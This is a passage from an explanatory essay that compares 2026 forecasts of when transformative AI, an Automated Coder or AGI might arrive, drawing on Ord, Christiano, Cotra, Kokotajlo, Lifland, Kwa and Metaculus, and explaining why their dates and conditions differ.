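In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick a side between short and long timelines. His reason is that experts who have seen the same evidence still disagree. In July, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would at least double the pace of science and be capable of taking over the world. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

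Ord includes late dates mainly because mastering one benchmark does not show how many other abilities are still missing. He also expects growth in computing power to slow. On this view, evidence about how many abilities are missing could change his forecast a great deal, while a model arriving three months early would hardly change it.

The disagreement may not be very informative. The AI Futures Project suspects that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. A gap of 69 years between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many were not carefully considered. But the project's own history supports Ord's view, since corrections to one model moved its main date by about five years.

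Forecasters known for short timelines can also give a wide range of dates. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance of the Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Kokotajlo, whose median was earlier, still gave a 6% chance that AGI would not exist in 2050.

### Christiano and Cotra

In March 2026, Paul Christiano, who had argued for continuous progress in 2021, wrote that progress was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021. In the statement, which Wiblin quotes, he said that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends" and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, but he gave no median.

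A forecaster who accepts Christiano's statement has one less reason to rule out an early date, but could still put the probability of AGI within four years well below one half.

Forecasters can also update on Cotra's scored predictions. The estimate that AI was progressing 30% to 50% faster than expected would, if applied mechanically, shorten a six-year wait to between 4.0 and 4.6 years. But ten easily specified tasks are a weak basis for such a change, and excitement can distort the scoring. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how Cotra, after a rush of news about AI proving theorems, concluded that one forecast about mathematics papers had clearly failed, then checked and found the result more ambiguous.

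### What the dates refer to

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from many people. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update reported that Metaculus's median date for AGI was February 2033 as of 4 September 2026. If that is the same question Wiblin followed, the median had moved nine months earlier since January, reversing about a third of the 28 months it had moved later during 2025.

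| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, using uplift only | Automated Coder | Median October 2027 | August 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median November 2028 | August 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028 | July 2026 |
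| Kwa | 99% automation of AI research | Median 2032 | February 2026 |
| Metaculus | AGI | Median February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | July 2026 |

The two dates that readers quoted from the project's forecast site are Kokotajlo's. His October 2027 date is earlier than the simple formula's May 2028 because the full model lets uplift double faster as the Automated Coder approaches. Overall, the project's forecasts moved slightly earlier between April and August.

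The forecasts differ in their conditions as well as in the difficulty of their milestones. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by October 2027 on that condition, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance by that date is 35%. Metaculus users have to account for such slowdowns in their forecasts. Kwa also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and on that condition he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls. Developers have already expanded pretraining, reinforcement learning and the time models spend thinking. Kwa thinks one or two more such opportunities could keep progress going, in which case a series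 of one-off gains would be enough to prevent a stall.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians are two years apart, even though they share a model, a milestone and a condition. They choose different values for some parameters, but according to an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, the biggest difference outside the model is intuition. To Kokotajlo, recent progress in coding agents seems to lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.
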